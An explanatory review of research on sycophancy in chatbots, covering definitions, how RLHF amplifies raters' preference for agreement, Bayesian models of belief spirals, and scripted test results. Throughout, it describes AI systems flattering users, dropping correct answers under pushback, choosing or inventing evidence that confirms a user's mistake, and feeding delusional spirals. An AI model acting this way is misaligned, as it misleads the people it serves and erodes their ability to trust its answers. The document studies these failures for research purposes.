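# Sycophancy in conversational agents and the design of disagreement

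## What counts as sycophancy, and what counts as disagreement

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a conversational agent to agree with, validate or praise its user more than the evidence warrants. A conversational agent is any program that people talk or write to in ordinary language, such as a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, an AI tutor, a voice assistant or a robot that speaks. Most current ones run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic documented the tendency systematically in 2022, and newspapers covered it in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers in the area for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but that they agreed much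 less about what it is.

Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a false claim that anyone can check, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers call such an objection pushback, whether or not it brings new evidence. Social sycophancy means giving unwarranted approval to the user's actions, self-image or framing of a situation, often where there is no checkable answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins. The human verdict was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

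Cheng and colleagues explain such replies with the idea of face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants others to respect. Positive face is the wish for affirmation, and negative face is the wish to be free of imposition. A chatbot can overprotect positive face with praise, and negative face by hedging or by never telling people that their question rests on a bad assumption. The current version of the group's test, ELEPHANT, scores four behaviours: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and siding with the user in a moral conflict. It is hard to show that a model overprotects face when no answer is correct, so the test compares models with people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that the moral conflicts allow a stricter check, because a model that tells both sides of a quarrel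 that they are right has contradicted itself.

### How developers train a chatbot

To build a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which teaches it grammar and a great deal of information, including common misconceptions. They then train it on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer.

Next, the chatbot produces two or more answers to the same question, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training pushes the chatbot towards higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

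The procedure rewards truth only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice it and prefer it. If they even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference, and training transfers it to the chatbot (how much it grows in the process is a mathematical question). Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% considered RLHF or similar preference training the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% thought users prefer sycophantic answers.

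### Five replies to one student

Suppose a student tells an AI tutor that heavier objects always fall faster, then adds "my teacher said so". The claim is partly right, but the word "always" makes it false. In air, resistance slows a light ball more than a heavy one of the same size, so a steel ball lands before a ping-pong ball. Without air, a hammer and a feather dropped together land at the same time.

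| Reply | What the tutor might write | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | "Yes, your teacher is right. Gravity pulls harder on heavy things, so they always fall faster." | Sycophantic |
| Evade | "What a thoughtful observation! Gravity is fascinating. Shall we look at the planets next?" | Sycophantic |
| Correct kindly | "In air, a steel ball does beat a ping-pong ball, and your teacher may have meant that. Take the air away and they land together." | Neither sycophantic nor over-corrected |
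| Correct bluntly | "No. Without air, all objects fall at the same rate." | Not sycophantic; over-corrected only if the student was due some support |
| Contradict everything | "Wrong. Weight never makes any difference, and your teacher doesn't understand physics." | Over-corrected |

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that helps to sort these replies. A reply is sycophantic when the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and the movement makes the reply less truthful, for example by leaving out a needed correction or an honest expression of doubt. The paper lists citing an authority as one such cue. The agreeing reply plainly meets all three conditions. The evasive reply says nothing false about physics, but it praises the student and leaves the error uncorrected, and the paper counts both groundless praise and omitted correction as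 movement towards the user. The kind correction gives the student credit without becoming less truthful, so it is not sycophantic. Politeness and empathy pass the test for the same reason.

People can still disagree about how to apply the rule. When three annotators applied it to 48 items, their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether the user had given a cue at all was only 0.46.

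Over-correction is the opposite failure, in which an agent disagrees with users who are right, or withholds support they deserve, as a side effect of reducing sycophancy. The tutor that contradicts everything over-corrects because it denies the part of the student's claim that is true. The blunt reply is harder to classify. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, imagine a user who believes that the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated them for it. Agreeing would be sycophantic, but a cold physics lecture that ignores the humiliation falls into what they call the "paternalism trap". The blunt reply would fall into it too if the student had mentioned being laughed at in class, but without that detail the reply is only curt.

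Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score truthfulness and emotional acknowledgement separately, and they criticise ELEPHANT for counting acknowledgement itself towards sycophancy. For a tutor the criticism seems right, since warmth that leaves the correction intact does the student no harm. People reading a conversation may still find warmth and sycophancy hard to tell apart. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read and rated conversations with chatbots, and the chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic.

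An agent can withhold affirmation without disagreeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) distinguishes an agent that affirms the user's views from a neutral one that lays out several perspectives and a challenging one that questions the user and offers counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone. An agent can also make room for disagreement without arguing by adding friction, a deliberate step in the interface that slows the user down or prompts reflection. For example, the tutor might ask the student to predict which ball lands first in a vacuum before showing a video of the drop.

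### Ignorance, invention and personalisation

A tutor that agrees with a student's mistake may simply have the physics wrong. Asking it the same question without the student's opinion shows whether it does. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies this check and counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model answers the neutral question correctly. The remaining errors are those the model makes because it goes along with the user.

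Hallucination is content with no basis in fact or in the available data. Unlike sycophancy, it can occur when the user has expressed no opinion. The two can combine, as when a tutor invents an experiment to support a student's claim. A sycophantic reply can also be accurate, if it includes only the facts that suit the user.

Personalisation is harder to distinguish from sycophancy, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, consider the boundary unclear in existing research. A workable rule is that the examples, pace and vocabulary may vary with the student but the physics may not. Personal details can also make flattery more persuasive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, imagine a user who plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. They argue that "great idea" alone might have little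 effect, but praise that cites the user's "expertise in finance" offers a reason for the plan. They present this as a proposition to be tested and have no data on it yet.

### When "my teacher said so" should count

An agent that never changed its answer would also be useless. Warranted updating means changing an answer when the user's evidence or argument justifies it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge whether an update is warranted by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. A teacher's word is some evidence, but very little against settled physics, so the tutor should explain its answer rather than change it. If the tutor had instead said that all objects land together, without exception, and the student replied that the class had dropped a steel ball and a ping-pong ball from the roof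 and the steel ball landed first, the tutor should revise its answer.

Current models respond to how well supported a claim appears, and this can lead them to wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues ran a scripted test, in which the user's messages are written in advance or generated by a program and no human takes part. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made it. A credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did. So "my teacher said so" probably sways them more than "I think so", although the test did not include schoolteachers.

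A related comparison shows why a low sycophancy score can mislead. On half of its questions, the models had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Much of the apparent difference in sycophancy arose because Opus 5 was less likely to change its answer at all, even to a correct one.

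### Trust and reliance

The harm done by the agreeing reply depends on what the student does with it. Trust is a user's belief about how dependable an agent is, and reliance is whether the user acts on its answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and warn against inferring one from the other. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

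In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between trust and use in interviews with eight graduate students. The students used AI despite distrusting it, and avoided asking human teaching assistants, whom they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but also the only option when stuck at 2 AM. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is.

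Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often the agent is right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from research on automation, which also requires the system's trustworthiness to cause the trust. If a user trusted an agent because it kept agreeing, that trust would not meet this standard, even if it happened to match how often the agent was right.

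Sycophancy makes trust harder to calibrate because the system's accuracy depends on whether the user has stated a view. A tutor might answer 95 of 100 neutral questions correctly but adopt the student's view whenever the student states one. A student who trusts it at 95% would be well calibrated on neutral questions but badly misled about every misconception they state, which is where they most need a tutor. Lowering trust in all its answers is a poor remedy because, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes, people may respond by avoiding the system altogether.

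### Human and machine flattery

The two kinds of flattery affect people in similar ways. Du and colleagues cite studies in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer, even when they recognised the praise as insincere or inaccurate.

Human and chatbot flattery differ in several ways. A human flatterer usually wants something from someone more powerful, chooses the moment, and often performs in front of colleagues who may mock the flattery. A chatbot has no career to advance, and Du and colleagues describe its flattery as mostly reactive. It agrees with the user's view once the user has stated it, and it may drop a position within minutes if the user presses. The conversation is also private, which may be the most important difference, since nobody else is there to show doubt. Du and colleagues add that machine flattery lacks the smile and the nod,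 but this is less true of embodied agents, which have a visible or physical form such as an avatar or a robot body.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers object to the term because a sycophant, in ordinary English, wants something. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that language models have no interests and so cannot flatter anyone. They would call the models complacent, because training and design have left them with a tendency to let the user's claims stand. They worry that calling models sycophantic invites people to blame the model's character, when developers chose the reward signals. They also argue from etymology. The Greek *sykophantēs*, "one who shows the fig", was a malicious accuser. Germani and Spitale repeat the account that he informed on illegal fig exporters, but Pulipaka and colleagues say nobody can substantiate it.

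The point about blame is a good one, but "complacency" also describes a state of mind in ordinary English, a kind of self-satisfaction. It fits the evasive tutor better than one that volunteers praise for a mediocre essay, yet unwarranted praise is among the behaviours that experts most readily recognise as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure how people perceive the replies. Most researchers have kept "sycophancy" but dropped the implied motive. Ye and colleagues, for example, treat it as a pattern in a model's outputs.

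Li and colleagues define sycophancy as a failure to keep social accommodation from compromising truthfulness, so approval counts only when it damages the answer. Broader definitions count the approving behaviour itself. The choice of definition affects results. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least. Experts also disagree. When Ye and colleagues had them rate 24 behaviours, the averaged ratings were very reliable (0.96 out of 1), but those of any single expert were not (0.18). The experts differed most from the broader definitions on softened criticism and a deferential tone, which they rated close to neutral on average.

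Experiments can partly test whether models do anything like seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader, checking facts, would see it. The user's false belief skewed the answers by about the same amount in both cases. If the models were seeking the user's approval, the effect would be expected to shrink when the user couldn't see the answer. However, the experiment covered only multiple-choice questions of fact, and praise and comfort may work differently.

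## Formal models of why agents agree and what agreement does to belief

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a formal model to derive how much raters' slight preference for agreement grows during RLHF. They represent a training run with a few quantities and prove what follows from them. Other researchers have modelled the user instead, to find out how steady agreement would affect the beliefs of someone who reasons without mistakes.

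### How training multiplies a preference

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. (It doesn't.) The model of training has four parts:

- The agreement indicator, $A$, is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it.
- The base policy is the chatbot before preference training. It gives each possible answer $y$ a probability, $p_{\text{base}}(y)$.
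- The reward, $r(y)$, is the reward model's score for that answer.
- The optimisation strength, $\beta$, sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Training maximises the average reward minus a cost for moving away from the base policy. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, divided by $\beta$. The policy that strikes the best balance is

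$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, preference training invents no new answers. It makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer.

If agreeing answers score 1 and correcting answers score 0, with $\beta = 1$, each agreeing answer gets a weight of $e$, about 2.72, and each correcting answer gets a weight of 1. A base policy that agrees 40% of the time then agrees $0.4 \times 2.72 / (0.4 \times 2.72 + 0.6)$, or about 64% of the time. A base policy that already has accurate information about muscle, and agrees only 2% of the time, rises to about 5%.

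| Agreement before training | After, $\beta = 1$ | After, $\beta = 2$ | After, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that a base policy with confident knowledge is almost unaffected. The right-hand column shows that this is true only under moderate pressure. In this example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^\beta$ whatever the starting point, so a small risk stays small only while $\beta$ is small.

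Their general theorem covers any pattern of rewards:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Covariance here measures whether two quantities tend to be high together across the base policy's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. In the 40% example, the covariance is 0.412 and $Z$ is 1.687, so agreement rises by 24 percentage points.

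When $\beta$ is small, agreement changes by roughly $\beta$ times the share of agreeing answers, times the share of correcting answers, times the gap between their mean rewards. Under weak optimisation, agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is the mean-gap condition. Under strong optimisation this condition can fail, because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight. Suppose one correction in twenty is so well explained that it scores 3, while other corrections score 0 and agreeing answers score 1. Agreement then rises from 40% to 48% at $\beta = 1$, but falls to 19% at $\beta = 2$ because the rare excellent corrections receive most of the weight. Rare but very charming flattery could likewise increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

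Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts $N$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. The change in agreement is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the user sees a correction only when all the drafts are corrections. In that case, agreement rises from a base rate of 40% to 64% with two drafts and 98% with eight. It rises from a base rate of 2% to 15% with eight drafts.

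### How raters tilt the reward

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers by the Bradley–Terry method, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_0))}}$$

Training applies this formula in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. The reward gap of 1 in the example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they choose it 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2, which at $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement from 40% to 45%. Stronger optimisation can amplify this slight preference. At $\beta = 5$, the same gap raises agreement to about 65%, as much as a gap of 1 does at $\beta = 1$.

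Whether the average reward favours agreement depends on the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive average, because raters who mildly prefer most agreeing answers but very firmly reject a few outrageous ones can bring it below zero. The result also assumes that Bradley–Terry scores can describe the raters' choices. When the scores fit those choices badly, the learned reward can favour correction even if the raters' average log-odds favour agreement.

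Raters may favor agreeing answers because they find them kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but leave testing this to others. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) offer another untested hypothesis, that stressful working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction, so that averaging their ratings would not remove the error.

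The evidence that raters lean towards agreement is mixed. An earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three large datasets of human choices. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment.

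These figures are evidence against the idea that people simply like being agreed with. They are less reassuring about training, since the formula can turn a small gap into a large change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained on data full of users who are right may learn that agreement in general is good. The formal model excludes this possibility because it gives each question its own perfectly learned reward.

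### A penalty for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a way to remove the rise while keeping the rest of what a model learns from preference training. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result, among all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the base policy does. They prove that exactly one such policy exists and that developers can reach it by subtracting an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer.

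The size of $\lambda$ follows from the reweighting formula. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting answers. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the agreeing rewards shrinks $m_1$ to $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1$. Agreement stays at its original level when the two averages match, so $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 = m_0$, and therefore

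$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example, $m_1$ is $e$, $m_0$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1, so $\lambda$ is 1. With this penalty, agreeing answers earn 0, the same as corrections, so the 40% stays at 40% and the 2% at 2%. Real rewards also vary within each group. The penalty doesn't change those differences, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one.

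The penalty only stops agreement from growing. A chatbot that endorsed a misconception 40% of the time before training still does so afterwards. Developers would also need a program that can recognise during training when a user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. If the program mistook true beliefs for false ones, the penalty would discourage deserved agreement and cause over-correction. If it missed subtle endorsement, such as a selective choice of facts, training could push the chatbot towards it. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every question would be impractical, so the paper suggests a single value for all of them, which holds down average agreement but allows it to rise on some questions.

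Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not test the penalty themselves. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### A test on public reward models

They tested whether real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took questions from standard factual question sets and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models, the largest of which has about 7 billion parameters.

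Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so they favoured correction on most prompts. The share was slightly higher for "Are you sure?". When the researchers applied best-of-N selection to a separate chatbot, sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

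The test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by instructing one chatbot either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the answers may also differ in warmth or confidence, and the reward models may have responded to those differences. The prompts are also uneven. One that the paper presents as a random draw asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a misconception. Leading developers use larger reward models that outsiders cannot examine. The proofs assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which real training does not have.

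### Agreement that nobody rewards

Sycophancy could arise even if neither raters nor developers valued agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, imagine a company that has advertised its model as highly reliable and wants it to look just as reliable on a topic where it is weaker. The user judges the model by its answers and sometimes checks them.

At first, the mathematics gives such a company a reason to exaggerate how far its model's answers depart from what users already think, rather than to confirm their views. Suppose a user expects a treatment to have no effect, while the model's evidence suggests an effect of 10. A very reliable model would give the evidence more weight and report, say, 8. A weaker one should stay closer to the prior expectation and report 4. Answers far from the user's expectation are therefore a sign of reliability,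 so the weaker model looks better if it reports more than 4. With these numbers, its best report is about 5.7 if users never check and 4.6 if they check everything.

The direction can reverse if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checks tend to expose the weaker model, so it does better with answers that users check less, and some of its reports then fall closer to the user's expectation than its evidence warrants. The result depends on that pattern of checking, and it also assumes that the company fixes its policy in advance, that the user knows the policy, and that the user's starting expectation is sound. The theory thus explains why a model might understate surprising evidence, but not why it would endorse a plain misconception. Most usefully, it predicts that sycophancy should vary with how reliable a model is on each topic, which rater bias alone does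 not predict. Cheng and Reshidi have no data on whether any developer's choices follow this logic.

### Why matching examples mislead a careful user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a chatbot user as a Bayesian, who assigns a probability to every hypothesis and, when evidence arrives, raises the probability of those that predicted it well. The user tells the chatbot which hypothesis they favour, and the chatbot replies with an example. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world, while a sycophantic one draws them from what would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. The user assumes in both cases that the examples come from the world.

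A puzzle with number triples shows how badly this assumption can mislead a user. Suppose the hidden rule is "three even numbers" but the user mentions a narrower idea, "even numbers going up by two". With numbers up to 100, the narrow rule allows 48 triples and the true rule allows 125,000. If 8-10-12 were drawn at random from the triples the hidden rule allows, it would be about 2,600 times more likely under the narrow rule. A user who had given the narrow rule a 1% chance and the true one 99% should then be 96% sure of the narrow rule after a single example. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the user had mentioned the narrow rule, so the example is no evidence for either rule. A random triple of even numbers, such as 40-12-86, would have refuted the narrow rule.

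Batista and Griffiths prove that such conversations leave the average belief of a population unchanged. Each user names a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot generates an example from that hypothesis. Across all users, the examples appear as often as the users expected, so they cannot shift the average. Individual users still become more certain. If 100 people each start 30% confident in the truth, about 30 will end up certain of the truth and 70 certain of something false. With an unbiased chatbot, all 100 would approach the truth.

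The result depends entirely on the user's mistake about where the examples come from. A user who knew that the chatbot was only illustrating their own idea would learn nothing from the example, and their confidence would stay the same. The chatbot does not need to flatter anyone or say anything untrue, since 8-10-12 does fit the hidden rule.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of the puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They recruited 557 people online, showed them 2-4-6, and asked them to guess the rule and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then supplied two more triples, and participants gave a new guess and rating after each. The rule was that all three numbers must be even.

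| Condition | How the agent chose its triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but break the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, only to praise and validate | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instruction | 5.9% |

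Default GPT-5.1 behaved much like the agent instructed to confirm. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default agent and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming agent and 56.8 with random sequences. About seven in ten people failed to find the rule even with random sequences, so unbiased evidence mainly made people doubt a wrong guess.

The researchers predicted that the confirming agent would produce fewer discoveries than the disconfirming agent, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The default agent did produce fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, though the result was only narrowly significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The gap between default and random sequences was much larger and clearly significant (p < 0.001), but that comparison was exploratory.

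Dropout also differed between conditions, with 16.1% of people in the random-sequence condition giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. If discouraged people left early, those who stayed were not typical. This difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if a similar share left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate with random sequences would still be about 25%, four times the default rate.

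It is less clear that the default agent was being sycophantic. The researchers list another possible cause, which is that GPT-5.1 was reasonably following instructions by treating a stated guess as a request for a matching example. The agreeable condition suggests that praise mattered less than the choice of examples, since people who received heavy validation from the agent found the rule at least as often as those with the default agent. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and nobody cared about the answer beforehand.

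### Delusional spirals

Some people have become convinced of something outlandish during long conversations with chatbots, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to a perfect reasoner. Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, and initially gives it a 50% chance. In each round, she says the claim is true with probability equal to her current belief in it, and otherwise says it is false. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial bot picks one at random, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making up evidence if necessary.

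The researchers varied how often the bot behaved sycophantically, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. A user who trusts the bot reaches that level once she has seen twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it. Impartial bots almost never caused spirals. A bot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten caused significantly more, and one that was always sycophantic caused them in half of its users. A user's first few opinions largely determined whether she spiraled. Bots that made things up at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals, so the feedback between user and bot did harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

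Forbidding the bot to invent evidence reduced the spirals but did not end them, because a bot that always picks supportive evidence when it exists can push the user further into error with only true statements. When she voices the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it, whereas an impartial bot would report such evidence only 40% of the time.

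Warning the user also made spirals much rarer. The simulated user knew the bot's strategy but had to estimate from the conversation how often the bot used it. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot when the true rate of sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the user noticed the pattern and stopped believing the bot. Selective truths were harder for her to detect than inventions, so the strictly factual bot was more effective at causing spirals in a warned user than the bot that could invent facts.

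The claim in the paper's title is strongest when applied to the warned user, but probability theory limits how often she can spiral. If she starts at 50% and understands the bot's strategy correctly, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. The high spiral rates occur for the trusting user, who calculates perfectly but is wrong about how her source behaves, like the user in Batista and Griffiths's model. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

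*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes similar spirals with equations from physics. In this model, a false belief sustains itself once the product of the bot's echoing and the user's love of flattery passes a threshold. The paper does not fit the equations to any data.

### From simulated users to real ones

Chandra and colleagues present their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist sycophancy, but the bound holds only if the conversation is the user's sole source of information, as it is in their simulation. Real users can ask a friend, look something up or close the window. Someone who reasons worse than the simulated user but talks to other people may therefore be safer.

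The simulated spiral rates also depend on how often a bot selects evidence to suit the user, which existing tests, including SycEval, do not measure. Chandra and colleagues draw on SycEval for a rough sycophancy rate of 50–70% in leading chatbots. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%.

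*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary sycophancy usually polarises people. In its experiment, a standard chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet participants' choices moved closer together on average after they talked to it. The belief models would predict the opposite if the chatbot offered only supporting evidence, so it probably also told people things they had not considered. Consistent with the models, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did.

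The simulated bot starts afresh in every round and reacts only to the user's latest opinion, whereas a real chatbot's replies also depend on its own earlier messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A version in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The largest accumulated influence, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones. These results describe which messages tend to follow others, and a worsening illness could produce some of the same pattern. Many of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary conversations go this way.

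## Scripted tests of assistants, tutors and medical advisers

In scripted tests, researchers can put the same question to a model many times and vary one thing, such as whether the user has suggested an answer. Logs of real conversations show what happened to the people in them, but researchers can't rerun those conversations with one message changed. Most published figures on how often models agree with people who are wrong come from scripted tests. These figures differ a great deal, partly because the tests use different scripts.

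The early tests were short. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers gave models questions that began with a user's views and checked whether the answers favored those views. Sharma and colleagues then challenged models' correct answers. SycEval (2025) used rebuttals that ranged from a simple contradiction to a fabricated citation, and SYCON Bench (2025) continued the pushback for five rounds. The models tested are now out of date, but newer tests build on the same designs.

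### A hint before the answer

In this design, the program asks a question neutrally, asks it again in a new conversation with a hint from the user, and compares the answers. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 this way, using the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. The imaginary student gave no hint, asked about one option ("Is it distance decay?"), or was undecided between two options.

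The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered 68% of questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by only about 8 points between helpful and misleading hints. Hints affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o, although GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable. When the models changed their answers, they usually changed to something the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1 nano switched to a mentioned option 18.8% of the time and to any other option 2.8% of the time.

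Arvin worries that such a tutor would help students who already have the right idea and hold back those who don't. The results offer only limited support for this, because the models replied with a single letter, and a tutor's explanation might still have revealed the mistake.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, used choices that have no right answer, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. The test covers 106 models and 20 decisions. It compares a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). The model must reply yes or no. In separate conversations, the program asks about the other name in the same way, so a model that simply prefers Luna gains nothing from it. Parikh also varied the neutral question, with these average rates of agreement:

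| Form of the question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? (only Luna named) | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Is Luna the better choice? (both names listed) | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more often with the tentative tag than with the confident one, whichever form the question took. Because the program asks about both names, a model that always picked the same winner would agree half the time. The average was 68%, so models must often have endorsed Luna to one user and Willow to another. Part of this may be reasonable, since "maybe?" can mean "might Luna be better?", and a model can say yes to that for both names. That reading is less natural when the question is whether to go with Luna, and there the gap between the tags was smaller but still about 21 points.

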